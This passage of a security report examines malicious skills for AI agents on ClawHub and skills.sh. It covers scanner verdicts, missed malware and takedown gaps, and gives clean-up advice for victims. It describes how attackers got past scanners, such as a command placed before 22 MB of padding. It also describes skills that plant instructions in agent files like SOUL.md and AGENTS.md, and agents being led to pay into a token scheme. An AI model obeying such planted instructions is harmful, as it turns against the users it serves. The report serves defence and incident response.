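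Publishers can appeal. They can also download the scan results for a blocked version, fix the problem and upload a new one. This helps honest authors whose skills were wrongly flagged, but it probably also helps attackers learn what to change.

### What the verdicts measure

*ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc and colleagues, reports ClawScan's verdicts on 67,453 public skills as of 31 May. ClawScan rated 61.9 percent clean, 37.8 percent suspicious and 0.3 percent (206 skills) malicious. Nearly all the verdicts came from one language model, GPT-5.5, and the published data include no human verdicts to compare them with. All the authors work for OpenClaw or NVIDIA.

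More than a third of skills are rated suspicious, so the rating does little to help users spot an attack. One skill with this rating controls Roku streaming devices and comes from a known OpenClaw maintainer. Its description doesn't make clear that it can also receive commands through Telegram, and it has no clear limits on who may send those commands. Koc and colleagues consider the skill genuine. A user could reasonably want to know about the Telegram connection, but a skill whose author deliberately hid such a connection might get the same rating.

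The malicious rating also covers more than malware. ClawScan gave it to a browser skill that openly promoted ways to get past websites' bot checks, and the person who installs that skill may not be a victim. In 50 of the 206 malicious cases, none of the three scanners had raised a warning, and ClawScan relied on other evidence, such as the skill's origin and moderation history.

OpenClaw's February and June announcements don't give a total for blocked uploads, so the 206 skills are the closest available figure for what screening stopped. The count is a poor measure because it covers only skills that were public on a single date, and probably leaves out many that ClawHub had already deleted. It also doesn't show how many people would have downloaded the blocked skills.

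### Malicious skills that stayed available

Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were its main defenses, and found five malicious skills that people could still download.

| Skill | What it did | Screening result |
|---|---|---|
| ai-tradingview-assistant-for-macos | Led to an infostealer through a fake prerequisite | Pass |
| tradingview-ai-indicator-assistant | Led to an infostealer through a fake prerequisite | No verdict |
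| omnicogg | Downloaded the infostealer AMOS | Overall pass |
| money-radar | Promoted the publisher's affiliate links | Not detected |
| letssendit | Collected cryptocurrency from agents for a token scheme | Not detected |

The failure to catch omnicogg is the hardest to excuse, because the security company JFrog had disclosed the skill in March and it was still available in mid-May. It also used the ClawHavoc attackers' server, which researchers had identified in February. The harmful command was at the start of a README file, followed by 22 MB of meaningless characters. Many scanners skip very large files to save time, so they would not have read the command. A hub could close this gap by holding any skill that contains a file its scanner skipped. People can also notice such a file, since 22 MB of text would normally fill thousands of pages.

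OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. That count includes only the skills Unit 42 found and reported, so we can't use it to calculate what share of malicious skills the screening missed. Unit 42's finding also predates SkillSpector.

In April, more than two months after the VirusTotal checks began, Tencent scanned more than 50,000 ClawHub skills with AI-Infra-Guard. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports that the scan still found known malicious samples, along with newer, better-hidden attacks. OpenClaw later added Tencent's scanner to ClawScan.

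OpenClaw has also released ClawScan as a program that anyone can run with the hub's own settings, and publishes a dataset alongside it that is updated weekly. This lets researchers test the screening without waiting for the hub to publish figures, but it also lets attackers check their skills against the scanner.

### Three passes on skills.sh

Skills.sh publishes verdicts from outside scanners next to its listings. On 29 November, three days after AIR publicly described the TrojanPony campaign, Zahn found that Skills.sh still listed the campaign's fake ponytail skill, which installs a Windows trojan. The page showed an installation command and passing verdicts from Gen Agent Trust Hub, Socket and Snyk.

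The validly signed Notepad++ updater that starts the infection may have misled all three scanners, so their passes may not be independent confirmations. Zahn notes that a pass means only that a scanner found nothing. In June, Trail of Bits had usually needed less than an hour to get test skills past the scanners then built into skills.sh.

A skill can also pass an audit despite behavior that a user would want to know about. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *edgeone-clawscan* (2026), an audit dated 16 April, rates a security-checking skill safe while listing external downloads, local commands and the transfer of information about the user's system to the vendor. The auditor accepted the transfer because the skill's documentation discloses it and users can turn it off. That is reasonable, but someone who saw only the word "Pass" wouldn't know about the transfer. The audit also doesn't cover any changes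 made to the skill after that date.

Neither Zahn nor ThreatRoundup reports a reply from skills.sh about the fake ponytail. Vercel, which operates skills.sh, had removed the copied Paperclip skills within 12 hours of a report in August, but the TrojanPony listing suggests that public disclosure doesn't always lead to the same response.

### Why copies survive a takedown

All 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues reported were eventually taken down or removed from the hubs' listings. A skill that is only delisted is harder to find but still online on GitHub.

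ClawHub stores its own files, yet copies of skills it deleted remained in its public backup on GitHub. OpenSourceMalware raised the problem with OpenClaw several times, but the backup still contained malicious skills when the researchers wrote about it in February.

Forks cause the same problem on a larger scale. The 413 forks of the TrojanPony fakes belong to other GitHub accounts, so they stayed online when the original account disappeared. Some of the forks' owners may not know they are distributing malware.

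Taking down the attacker's server can disable many copies at once, as it did with the 40 skills that relied on the fake OpenClawCLI website. TrojanPony is harder to stop this way because its trojan has 64 backup addresses. ThreatRoundup reports that the newest server's address and at least one backup still worked on 26 November. The main ClawHavoc server also stayed in use for months after its disclosure.

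None of these measures removes a skill from a user's computer. The agent can keep loading the installed copy, and any malware the skill brought in keeps running, so victims need to find out that they are affected. OpenClaw says it will make a public disclosure if a failure in ClawHub lets malicious content reach users, or if users need to replace credentials, but this won't help users who don't see the disclosure.

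### What a victim should do

Clean-up depends on whether the skill or its setup steps ran unknown code. Money-radar, for instance, only affected the agent's recommendations, so deleting it and checking the agent's settings may be enough. If unknown code did run, the victim should treat the whole computer as compromised, because the code could have changed almost anything the user could change.

The victim should first stop the agent and take the computer offline. This interrupts any upload in progress and keeps the attacker from sending new commands. Disconnecting matters with TrojanPony because its trojan downloads further modules, including the one that steals credentials. If the agent runs on a rented server, the victim has to stop it there, since disconnecting a laptop won't affect it.

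The user should remove the skill, because the agent could otherwise open it again in a later session. Recording the skill's name, version and installation date first helps establish what happened and how far back to look. A user with several agents should check each one's skill and plugin folders. For TrojanPony, AIR's warning signs include a Windows program next to files named gup.xml and libcurl.dll in one of those folders.

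Any lines that the skill added to persistent instruction files, such as SOUL.md or AGENTS.md, remain after its folder is deleted. The victim should check for them by reading these files in a text editor or comparing them with an older copy. Asking the affected agent to check is risky because it would read the planted lines as instructions.

The victim should also check the computer's scheduled tasks, the agent's settings and the list of keys accepted for remote login. Some ClawHavoc skills left a scheduled task, and TrojanPony's trojan creates four. TrojanPony also makes Microsoft Defender skip the folders it uses, so a clean Defender scan offers little reassurance.

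AIR recommends that TrojanPony victims reinstall Windows. Reinstalling is more work than deleting the files by hand, but it doesn't depend on finding every change. Restoring a backup of the agent's files afterwards could bring the planted instructions back, so victims should check the backed-up files too.

The victim should replace every password, key and token that the agent or the malware could have reached, not just those the skill was supposed to use. An infostealer copies whatever it finds, and there may be no record of what it took. The victim has to do this on a clean device, since malware on the affected one could steal the new credentials too. A victim with a second device should start right after disconnecting the affected one, because a thief can use stolen credentials within minutes.

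Zahn advises TrojanPony victims to start with GitHub tokens, which the attacker has used to put malware in other people's projects. Email accounts are also urgent because an attacker can use them to reset other passwords. Victims have to cancel old keys, which may still work after new ones are created, and sign out of all active sessions. A cryptocurrency wallet's private key can't be changed, so the owner has to move the money to a new wallet.

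Victims should check their accounts for misuse, since an attacker may have used a stolen credential before it was replaced. AIR advises them to search their GitHub security log for commits and workflows they didn't create. A malicious workflow can send out a project's new secrets as soon as the owner adds them, so the owner should remove it before replacing those secrets. Other possible signs of misuse are new forwarding rules in email accounts and unexplained charges on AI accounts. The checks should go back to the day the victim installed the skill and continue for some time after the clean-up, since attackers may wait before using what they stole.
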